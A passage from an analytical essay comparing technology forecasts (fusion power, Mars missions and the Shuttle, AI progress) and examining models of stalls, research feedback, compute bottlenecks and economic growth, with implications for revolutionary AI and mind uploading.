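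Congress never funded the reference case, which needed $755 million in 1982 and $794 million in 1986, in 1978 dollars. *Data for Figures*, an appendix from Congress's former Office of Technology Assessment, lists the actual budgets and price indexes. Adjusted for inflation, the budgets were about $300 million in 1982 and $180 million in 1986. Even the plan for 2005 needed $403 million and $506 million in those years.

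Official target dates for fusion power shifted with its funding. Rowberg (2000), in *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program*, traces them through four decades of committee reports. In 1974 officials expected a demonstration plant in the late 1990s. Two years later the administration chose a slower pace, and the date became 2005 to 2010. Congress objected, and the *Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act* (1980) made a demonstration plant at the turn of the century a national goal. But Congress did not appropriate the money the act had authorised. GAO's *Status Of DOE's Implementation Of The Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act* (1983), an audit for Congress, found that the 1983 budget was 24% below the act's level and that the Department of Energy had dropped both reactors the act called for. By 1984 officials were telling Congress that practical fusion power was 40 to 50 years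 away.

In 1990, the Fusion Policy Advisory Committee, an expert panel, planned a demonstration fusion plant by 2025 and a commercial one by 2040, provided that funding rose at once. According to Dean's *Fifty years of U.S. fusion research*, the plan needed the yearly budget to rise from $318 million in 1990 to $620 million in 1996. Congress provided $244 million that year.

These forecasts were wrong about when fusion power would arrive, because predicting a date also requires predicting whether someone will fund the work. Their estimates of how hard the engineering would be remain mostly untested, a point fusion researchers tend to stress. Columbia Engineering's *Why Fusion was Always 30 Years Away* blames decades of funding at a "sub-critical level", and Dean, who makes a similar case, chaired the group behind the 1976 plan.

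The Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor, one part of the plan that was funded, provides a partial test of the plan's forecasts. ERDA expected it to start in mid-1981. According to GAO, it produced its first plasma in December 1982, and the Department of Energy hoped that in 1986 it would release as much fusion energy as it absorbed, a gain of 1. Its best gain was 0.28, in 1994. ITER's first-plasma date has also slipped by more than a decade, although governments had agreed to build it. Low budgets explain why later machines were never built, but physicists and engineers were also too optimistic about the ones that governments funded.

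### Mars, the Shuttle and Starship

On 4 August 1969, two weeks after the first Moon landing, the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun presented a Mars plan to the Space Task Group. NASA's *Manned Mars Landing* records that his team had 30 days to prepare it. The plan called for people to reach Mars in 1982, according to New Space Economy. Thomas Paine, who ran NASA, also thought the date of a voyage to the planets "could be the early 1980s", as quoted in *Humans to Mars*, a history of Mars planning. The Task Group's final report was more cautious. Its long-term goal, according to NASA, was a human mission to Mars before the end of the century, which was also much too early.

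Elon Musk's dates for Mars come mostly from TRT World's *Mission impossible* (2025).

| Forecast made | Event | Date or price forecast | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | People on Mars | 1982 | Not yet |
| 1969 | People on Mars | Before 2000 | Not yet |
| Early 1970s | Shuttle cost per kg | $400–600 | $61,700 (2018 dollars) |
| 2016 | Starship cargo to Mars | 2022 | Not yet |
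| 2016 | Starship crew to Mars | 2024 | Not yet |
| 2022 | People on Mars | 2029 at the earliest | Still open |
| 2025 | Uncrewed Starship to Mars | End of 2026, "50-50 chance" | Dropped |

Like ERDA's dates, the 1969 dates depended on funding, and NASA's budget was already falling when von Braun spoke. The Shuttle is a fairer test because the government paid for it and NASA built it. After adjusting for inflation (a dollar in the early 1970s bought about six times as much as in 2018), launching a kilogram on the Shuttle cost roughly twenty times what experts had expected. Their estimate assumed frequent flights, but the Shuttle never flew that often.

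Starship's delays are harder to blame on politicians, because SpaceX sets its own Mars schedule. *SpaceX Scrubs 2026 Starship Mars Mission* (Planet Earth & Beyond, 2026), a hostile commentary, reports that by August 2025 Musk had lowered the odds of a 2026 flight to a "slight chance", and that he later called the mission a distraction. SpaceX chose to focus on the Moon instead, after pressure from NASA. The next launch window for Mars is in late 2028 or early 2029 (Pombo, 2026, *SpaceX posterga el viaje al Planeta Rojo para priorizar la Luna*).

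Starship thus resembles fusion on a shorter timescale. In 2016 its first cargo flight was forecast to be six years away, and in late 2026 it is still at least two years away. The wait has shortened, but the date has slipped by at least six years. Starship has made real progress, including reaching orbit, but it must still demonstrate major capabilities before it can fly the planned Moon and Mars missions, according to *SpaceX's Starship just turned 10 years old* (Jones, 2026).

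### AI forecasts before the current boom

For decades, predictions of human-level AI had a reputation much like fusion's. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied a database of 95 such predictions. The most common prediction was that human-level AI was 15 to 25 years away. Experts disagreed widely, and their predictions looked no different from those of non-experts or from older predictions that had already failed. This was good evidence that nobody knew when human-level AI would arrive, though not that it was far off.

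Kurzweil's predictions are unusual because he gave so many of them dates. In 2010 he graded his own predictions for 2009 and marked 86% of them correct. Volunteers organised by Armstrong later marked more than half of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 as false. The two sets of predictions were for different years, and many were loosely worded, so the results also depend on who graded them. Kurzweil's best-known prediction, made in 1999, is that AI will reach human level by 2029, and it is still open.

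Pessimists' predicted dates can be even harder to check. Huebner calculated that the world would reach 90% of its possible technology in 2018. That can't be confirmed even now, because the total includes all future inventions. His formula also gives a rate that could be tested, about 27 important innovations worldwide in 2018, compared with 34 in 2004. But testing it would require a new list of innovations, compiled to the same standards as Bunch and Hellemans's and with enough hindsight to know what mattered.

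The researcher Ajeya Cotra made the best-known AI forecast of the early 2020s. In 2020 she estimated how much computing power human-level AI might need, using comparisons with the human brain and other biological benchmarks, and how fast the computing power available to developers was growing. Her method gave a date in the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that most of her assumptions held up well but judges the date about twenty years too late. That judgment is based on newer forecasts, which mostly range from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and it could still prove wrong because human-level AI doesn't exist yet.

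### Eighteen months of scored forecasts

Short-range forecasts can be checked once their dates have arrived. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored his own AI forecasts of the previous 18 months alongside those of AI researchers, company leaders, the public and "superforecasters", people with the best records at predicting world events. He found that nearly all of them had expected too little progress, as he reported in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

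| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours by end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI | 4% by end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
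| OpenAI and Anthropic's annualised revenue | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open maths problem | About 2054 (AI researchers) | Solution announced in September 2026 |
| Large effects on GDP and jobs | Not by now (most forecasters) | None so far |

The largest error was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences forecast when AI would solve something like a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven problems that each carry a $1 million prize. Their median date was about 2054. Twenty-one months later, OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the seven. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027.

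Superforecasters and the public underestimated the pace of AI progress the most, while AI experts underestimated it by less. Company leaders slightly overestimated it, and what they expected within six months usually took six to eighteen months. *AI 2027*, a scenario that many readers had considered extreme, was one of the most accurate forecasts. Events have moved at 70–90% of its pace, though the largest AI company was earning about $65 billion a year in September 2026, compared with $38 billion in the scenario.

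Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, but he didn't know whether that would last, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged low test scores. When a score rises from 2% to 4%, the odds of a correct answer roughly double, from 1 to 49 to 1 to 24. The same doubling would take a score of 10% to about 18%, whereas adding two points would take it only to 12%. Test scores tend to follow an S-curve, so a forecaster who adds the same number of points each year will fall far behind the actual scores in the middle of the curve.

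If forecasters all assume the old trend will hold and the new one continues instead, their forecasts about AI capabilities will all be wrong in the same direction, so these misses are not separate pieces of evidence that forecasters are biased. Forecasters have also started to adjust. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in spring 2026, reported that within nine months both groups had raised their expectations of AI's impact.

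### Better machines, familiar offices

Forecasts of AI's effects on the world have a different record from forecasts of its abilities. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted that within five years computers would read medical scans better than any radiologist and the profession would disappear. Radiologists are still in demand, and their numbers should grow by about 26% over the coming decades, according to Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026).

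Hinton has since given two explanations for his mistake about radiologists' jobs. As software made reading scans faster and cheaper, hospitals ordered more scans instead of employing fewer radiologists. He had also based his idea of the job on one former student, who disliked dealing with people and only interpreted scans. Hinton was closer to the truth about the technology than about jobs, since regulators have approved around a hundred AI systems for reading scans. Hanania makes the same distinction for AI as a whole in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, arguing that people who predicted rapid improvement were right, but that the growth and job losses others expected to follow have not appeared.

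### Large machines and fast-changing products

The forecast errors seem to depend partly on how many things have to go right. ERDA's reference case required four tokamaks in sequence: the test reactor, a machine for ignition or prototype work, an experimental power reactor and the demonstration plant. If each had an independent 80% chance of being funded, working and finishing on time, the chance of all four doing so would be 41%. A late machine also delays every machine after it.

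Reaching a test score or proving a theorem takes only one success, by anyone. If five AI laboratories each have an independent 30% chance of reaching a result by a given date, the chance that at least one succeeds is 83%. The figure is lower in practice because laboratories share methods and can fail together, but a disappointing model at one company doesn't stop the others. AI laboratories also release new models every few months, so they can correct a mistake quickly, whereas a mistake in a reactor may take years to repair.

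Launch costs fit this pattern reasonably well, since Terzi and Nicoli's model tended to underestimate how far they would fall. Starship fits less well, because SpaceX tests it often but still misses its Mars dates by years. However, a Mars mission requires a long sequence of steps to be finished before a fixed departure window. The planets line up only once every 26 months, so a rocket that misses the window by a month has to wait more than two years for the next one.

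Incentives also affect forecasts. ERDA's planners, von Braun and Musk all wanted support for the projects they were forecasting. AI company leaders have the same motive and have also been too optimistic, but by months rather than decades. Wanting a project to succeed may explain why forecasts are too optimistic, but the size of the error depends more on the length of the sequence of steps involved.

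### Which forecasts people remember

All these comparisons depend on which forecasts someone chose to collect. Suppose experts make 100 forecasts and half come true. If people remember 80% of the failures but only 10% of the successes, they will recall 40 failures and 5 successes and conclude that experts are wrong 89% of the time.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) shows how much the choice matters. The site tracks the "loudest public predictions" about AI. Of the five it had settled by August 2026, only one was correct, the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The misses include Hinton's prediction, and Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Todd covered much of the same period and found that people had expected too little progress. Both can be right, because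 bold claims attract attention while cautious forecasts that turn out too low rarely make news. It is also easy to forget that most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP and jobs.

Pessimists' failed forecasts are also easy to forget. For example, none of the ceilings on life expectancy that Oeppen and Vaupel collected became a joke like the one about fusion. Takeda and colleagues searched for phrases such as "years away", which would have led them towards authors who were already thinking about delays.

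The fairest way to judge forecasts is to fix the questions before anyone knows the answers, ask many people and score every reply. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which Todd joined in August 2025, does this. But its record is short and covers a period of unusually fast progress, so we can't yet tell whether the same forecasters would notice in time if AI stalled.

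## What a slowdown would imply for forecasts of revolutionary AI and mind uploading

Some writers treat a general slowdown as enough to rule out mind uploading. Curmedgeon's Corner, a pseudonymous writer in the magazine *Aporia*, cites the 2023 study of disruptive papers and patents, a fall in innovations per person and Cowen's *The Great Stagnation* to conclude that "you will never be able to put your brain into your computer". That evidence is weaker than it looks, because a data error produced most of the fall in disruptive patents, and innovations per person fell because the population grew faster than the number of innovations. The larger problem is predicting a particular technology's progress from an average. Chips improved by 35% a year while the American economy slowed, so a general slowdown is little evidence about AI or uploading unless they resemble the technologies that stalled.

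### How often technologies stall and restart

AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023) examines 11 long records of performance, such as the tallest structure, the fastest car and the highest temperature at which a material conducts electricity without resistance. The records contain 23 periods of progress, which lasted 20 years on average, and 18 plateaus, which lasted 21. Most of the plateaus ended within the period the data cover. The height record did not rise for 46 years from 1963, and the record for superconductors did not rise for 27 years from 1988. Lasers raised the greatest artificial light intensity ten-billion-fold in 16 years, but the record then went unbroken for 19.

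The periods of progress in these figures add up to about 460 years and ended in a plateau 18 times, which gives a rough base rate of 4% a year for an improving technology to stall. At that rate, the chance of at least one stall is about 18% over five years, a third over ten and 80% over forty. A stall is therefore much less likely to upset a forecast that needs five more years of AI progress than a forecast of uploading that needs forty years of better brain mapping. Brain mapping would probably stall at least once, perhaps for decades, which is a reason to expect uploading later but not to rule it out.

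The base rate could easily be wrong for AI. AI Impacts identified the plateaus by eye, without statistical tests. Eight of the 11 records come from its earlier search for sudden jumps in technology, and a record that jumps is more likely to have been flat beforehand. None of the records measures software. Human spaceflight is an extreme case even among these records, many of which stalled. The greatest altitude people had reached had not changed for 53 years when AI Impacts published, the longest plateau in the collection, and Artemis II only just broke that record.

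### Cheap trials and expensive ones

AI Impacts suggests several causes of plateaus, including physical limits, regulation, research effort moving elsewhere, and a basic design that has already been perfected. These causes, and the cost of trying something new, affect some fields much more than others.

| Field | One trial | Time per trial | Who must approve it | Main physical limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
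| Tokamaks | A new machine, up to €22 billion | Years to decades | Nuclear regulators | Small plasmas lose heat quickly |
| Rockets | A test flight | Months | Launch regulators | The energy in chemical fuel |
| Drugs against ageing | A trial in people, about $50 million | Years | Medicines regulators | People age slowly |
| Brain mapping | A map, 33 person-years of checking for a fly | Years | Almost nobody, for dead tissue | The volume of tissue to scan |
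| AI software | A training run, very cheap at small scale | Minutes to months | Usually nobody | Computing power |

AI software has the advantage over fusion in almost every respect. A developer can test many ideas on small models in the time it takes to weld one joint in a tokamak, and a failed test doesn't damage any equipment. So the stall in fusion is weak evidence about AI, even if diminishing returns caused it.

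The advantage shrinks for the largest models. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading training runs can take three months or more. The approval column could also change if governments develop ways to slow or pause automated AI research, as Chan and colleagues want them to. The group includes senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic as well as academics.

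Uploading is more like fusion. Researchers can work on worms and flies fairly cheaply, but a human scan would be one enormous project with an uncertain result. Regulation is a smaller obstacle than it is for drugs, as long as the tissue is dead. If fusion stalled because each new machine became too expensive, human brain mapping could stall for the same reason, since imaging alone could cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

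### Accelerating returns and the complexity brake

Kurzweil bases his forecasts on a rule about technology in general, so he expects AI and uploading to arrive together. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes his claim that the twenty-first century will bring 20,000 years of progress at the rate of around the year 2000. The number follows if the pace doubles every decade, because ten decades at 2, 4, 8 and eventually 1,024 times the starting pace add up to 20,460 years. Progress should then be several times as fast now as it was in 2000. AI's abilities might have sped up that much, but progress in productivity, life expectancy and fusion has not.

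Kurzweil's best evidence comes from computing. *Where will technology lead us?* (Kurzweil, 2002) plots 49 computing devices from the previous century and finds exponential growth through five successive technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Kurzweil also cites the shrinking gaps between milestones. People took some 5,000 years to get from the horse-drawn cart to the car, but less than a century to get from the car to the Moon. The book chapter *Machines of Loving Grace* objects that his chart of milestones shows a countdown to the present on a logarithmic scale, not an exponential trend. People remember recent events in more detail than ancient ones, so the gaps on such a list would shrink towards the present whatever the true pace of progress.

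In 2011 Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves proposed a "complexity brake", arguing that the human brain gets harder to understand as scientists learn more about it, because each discovery reveals further variation. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* outlines how this applied to AI. Human-level AI needs software as well as fast hardware, and Allen saw three ways to get the software: understand the brain in detail, duplicate a brain, or build something equivalent from scratch. He thought the necessary understanding would not arrive by 2045 unless science sped up massively.

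Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil Responds*, complained that Allen had ignored the arguments of his 2005 book. Cannon (2011) gave a more useful reply in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, pointing out that scanning lets people model systems they don't understand. Neither scanning nor understanding the brain turned out to matter much for AI. Developers instead made rapid progress by training models on text and on problems with checkable answers. The complexity brake may be real, but it applies to neuroscience, which today's AI hardly uses.

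Uploading depends on that science. An emulation would require knowing the rules by which each part of the brain behaves, though Cannon is right that it would not require a theory of thought. Scientists learned how many signals bypass the roundworm's wiring only after they had mapped that wiring, which fits Allen and Greaves's description well.

Modis argues, against Kurzweil, that exponential growth flattens into an S-curve. Kurzweil answers that when one technology flattens, a new one takes over, as transistors did from vacuum tubes. AI Impacts' records partly support both men, because progress usually resumed, often with a new basic design, but only after an average wait of 21 years. If Kurzweil's law held for technology in general, there would be no such wait. The law does describe computing well, which is good news for AI and for the hardware that emulations would run on. Brain scanning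 has no comparable record of new methods promptly replacing old ones.

### When AI supplies the research effort

Kurzweil's idea that better tools build better tools has an exact form in the idea production function. Its full version puts an exponent λ (lambda) on research effort:

growth rate of *A* = *c* × *A*^−β × *S*^λ

As before, *A* is the level of the technology, *S* is the effective number of researchers and β sets how fast ideas get harder to find. If researchers duplicate each other's work, λ is below 1. Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1 for their main results.

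Now suppose AI does all the research. A better algorithm lets the same chips run more AI researchers, so research effort grows in proportion to the technology, and *S* = *k* × *A*. Substituting this gives

growth rate of *A* = *c* × *k*^λ × *A*^(λ − β).

Each doubling of *A* still makes the next percentage gain harder, by a factor of 2^β. But it also brings in more researchers, who speed up progress by a factor of 2^λ. When λ is larger than β, growth gets faster even though ideas are getting harder to find. Chan and colleagues define the returns to research effort as

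*r* = λ ÷ β.

Above 1, progress accelerates. At exactly 1 it continues at a steady percentage rate, and below 1 it fades.

| Technology | β | *r* | Growth rate after each doubling of *A* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole US economy | 3.4 | 0.3 | 81% lower |
| AI software | 1.01 | 1.4 | 31% higher |
| Computer chips | 0.2 | 5 | 74% higher |

The same feedback would fade quickly in a technology that behaved like the whole economy and explode in one that behaved like chips. The choice of λ hardly affects this result. When Bloom and colleagues lowered λ to three quarters, their estimates of how fast research productivity falls also shrank. That lowers β by about as much, so *r* stays near 5 for chips and 0.3 for the economy. Both values are probably too high for this purpose, because Bloom and colleagues counted spending on equipment as research effort, whereas an explosion driven by software would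 add researchers without adding equipment.

An older calculation by Naam, in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, illustrates low returns. He assumes that designing a mind twice as intelligent takes four times the ability, an *r* of one half. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a successor 41% better than itself (the square root of 2). That successor could improve on itself by 19% and the next by 9%, and the total gain would never exceed a doubling of the first AI's intelligence. The outcome depends entirely on the assumed difficulty, which nobody had measured.

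### Estimates for AI software

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, tried to measure the returns by comparing how quickly algorithms became more efficient with how quickly the number of research papers grew in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Their central estimates of *r* lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% intervals are wide, and only the one for language models (1.07 to 3.2) lies wholly above 1.

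Chan and colleagues calculate what the average of these estimates would imply. Training algorithms now double in efficiency about every 4.5 months. With λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, each doubling would take 76% as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as it is now.

If the same series continues, the doublings add up to infinite progress after about 19 months. That is impossible, so the formula must fail at some point. Chan and colleagues accept that *r* will eventually drop below 1 as AI approaches physical limits, but nobody knows how much progress is possible before then. They also warn that economists have tested such models on growth of a few percent a year, far slower than the progress considered here.

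Faults in the data could make the estimate of *r* too low or too high. Counting papers on language misses ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, a technique in language models that came largely from computer vision. If research effort across all the relevant fields grew more slowly than the papers Ho and Whitfill counted, the true *r* is higher. It is lower if larger computers produced some of the gains. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the improvement may come from better training data and from a handful of methods that work best at large scale. Those methods would help much less if AI researchers had to work with a fixed stock of chips.

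Another limit is how much research can be done at the same time. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens (pieces of text) a day, and that a day of research takes an AI about 500,000 tokens. If expert-level AI needed no more computing power than today's models, that would be enough for about 20 million AI researchers. But researchers still have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones, so, as Ho and Whitfill point out, adding more researchers can't speed up progress indefinitely.

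### Computing power and other weak links

AI systems doing research need chips to run experiments as well as to think. Ho and Whitfill estimate that about two thirds of AI research spending goes on computing. Under a common economic assumption, doubling the number of researchers without adding chips would then raise research effort by only 26% (2 to the power of one third). That cuts *r* to a third of its value and brings all their central estimates below 1. The same data therefore point to an explosion if research depends only on the number of researchers, but to a fading boost if it depends this much on computing.

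The bottleneck could also be tighter than that. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give a formula for what happens when machines become infinitely good at some tasks and no better at the rest:

gain in output = (1 ÷ (1 − *s*))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ)).

Here *s* is the share of costs spent on the tasks machines take over. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential, and the gain has a ceiling even with infinitely productive machines.

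Suppose half of spending on AI research goes to researchers and half to computing for experiments. The formula then shows how much an unlimited supply of free AI researchers could speed up progress. The last column gives the result if AI takes over the work that accounts for 99% of all costs.

| σ | Limit if AI takes over half of costs | Limit if AI takes over 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 times | 7 times |
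| 0.5 | 2 times | 100 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times | 10 billion times |

The 32-fold limit is close to the figure of about 30 in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, which uses the same value of σ. Even with progress capped at 30 times its current speed, a year's progress would take only 12 days. If σ were 0.3, even an unlimited number of researchers would barely speed up progress.

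Nobody has a reliable value of σ for AI research. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates it from data on four leading AI firms between 2014 and 2024. The paper finds that σ is near zero if researchers must test ideas at close to the scale of the largest models, in which case more researchers would achieve little without more chips. It finds that compute is much less of a bottleneck if small experiments predict what works at large scale. Scaling laws show that some such predictions succeed, but Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed.

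The type of progress also matters. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes efficiency gains, which let the same chips do more AI work, from capability gains, which reduce the share of tasks that only people can do. More copies of a model can bring research up to the ceiling in the table, but only a model that can do new kinds of work can raise that ceiling.

These arguments concern a sudden acceleration, and AI could become revolutionary without one. The time horizons of AI models have been doubling every few months with people still doing much of the research, and companies have kept buying more chips. If the feedback is weak, AI would keep improving at a pace set mainly by spending, computing power and human ideas.

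### Why the economy may respond slowly

Charles Jones observes in *AI and Our Economic Future* that people now have about 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s, but are not 100 million times as productive. Other tasks, such as deciding which hypothesis to test, still take human time.

Jones and Tonetti apply their formula to the whole economy with σ at 0.3. Software makes up about 2% of GDP, so infinitely productive machines for everything software does now would raise output by less than 1%. If machines became infinitely good at half of the work people do, which accounts for a third of GDP, output would rise by less than 20%. Even if they became infinitely good at 95% of tasks, output would be about 3.6 times as high, and growth would then slow to the rate at which people get better at the remaining 5%.

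Jones and Tonetti also simulate how automation might unfold, with machines helping to produce the ideas that automate further tasks. If AI continues the pattern of past automation in American business, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as quickly as in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030, nears 10% by 2040 and becomes infinite before 2060, unless some tasks always need people. Both simulations rest on weak data. With no records of which tasks firms had automated since 1950, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate which ones had been, which they call "heroic measurement".

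Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the gap between the two groups to this emphasis on weak links. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, expects automation to come sooner than Jones assumes, and therefore expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, add a feedback in which a richer economy pays for more research. In their simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to infinite growth within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation spreads to new tasks quickly enough.

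The disagreement is therefore mostly about how soon machines will take over the last human tasks. Growth theory does not determine when that will happen. Weak links limit AI's effect on GDP much more than they limit its capabilities, so slow GDP growth would be poor evidence that AI progress had stalled.

### Whether AI could speed up other sciences

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argued in a 2024 essay that powerful AI could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within five to ten years. He reasoned that a small number of discoveries drive much of biology, and that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often as people do. He expected unavoidable delays in experiments to prevent a larger speed-up.

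AI could increase the number of new treatments each year by much more than it speeds up the development of each one. Suppose a drug takes four years to design and six to test. If AI makes the design instant, each drug arrives in six years instead of ten, which is only 1.7 times as fast. If AI also finds ten times as many good candidates, and hospitals test them all at the same time, ten times as many drugs arrive each year after the first six-year wait. Amodei's forecast depends on this increase in the number of drugs, which would require many more patients, laboratories and trial staff. Treatments for ageing are the hardest case, because researchers have to wait to see whether people live longer.

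Extra ideas are of little use if testing does not speed up too. Suppose a laboratory proposes and tests ten hypotheses a month, and AI raises the number it proposes to a hundred. The laboratory still gets ten results a month, and its backlog grows by ninety hypotheses a month.

*AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) describes how AI can search the literature, write analysis code and run numerical experiments almost at once, while physical experiments may remain the slowest step. AI can still help scientists choose better experiments by comparing many hypotheses with past results. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) identifies validating AI-generated ideas as the biggest question for policymakers and science funders. The benefits of AI may also be uneven across fields, as Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) found in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but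 Contract Science's Focus*.

Brain mapping already shows how physical work limits the savings from AI. If PATHFINDER's 84-fold gain in correcting neurons held for a whole mouse brain, the total cost of the map would fall only 25- to 39-fold, because imaging would cost as much as before. Better tracing software could then cut the remaining cost by at most about half.

Advanced AI would therefore help uploading most by tracing neurons and building models from the results. It might also design better microscopes or learn the brain's rules from fewer experiments. But learning those rules would still require recordings of living brains, and someone would still have to build and run the machines that scan a dead brain, however quickly an AI could process the images.
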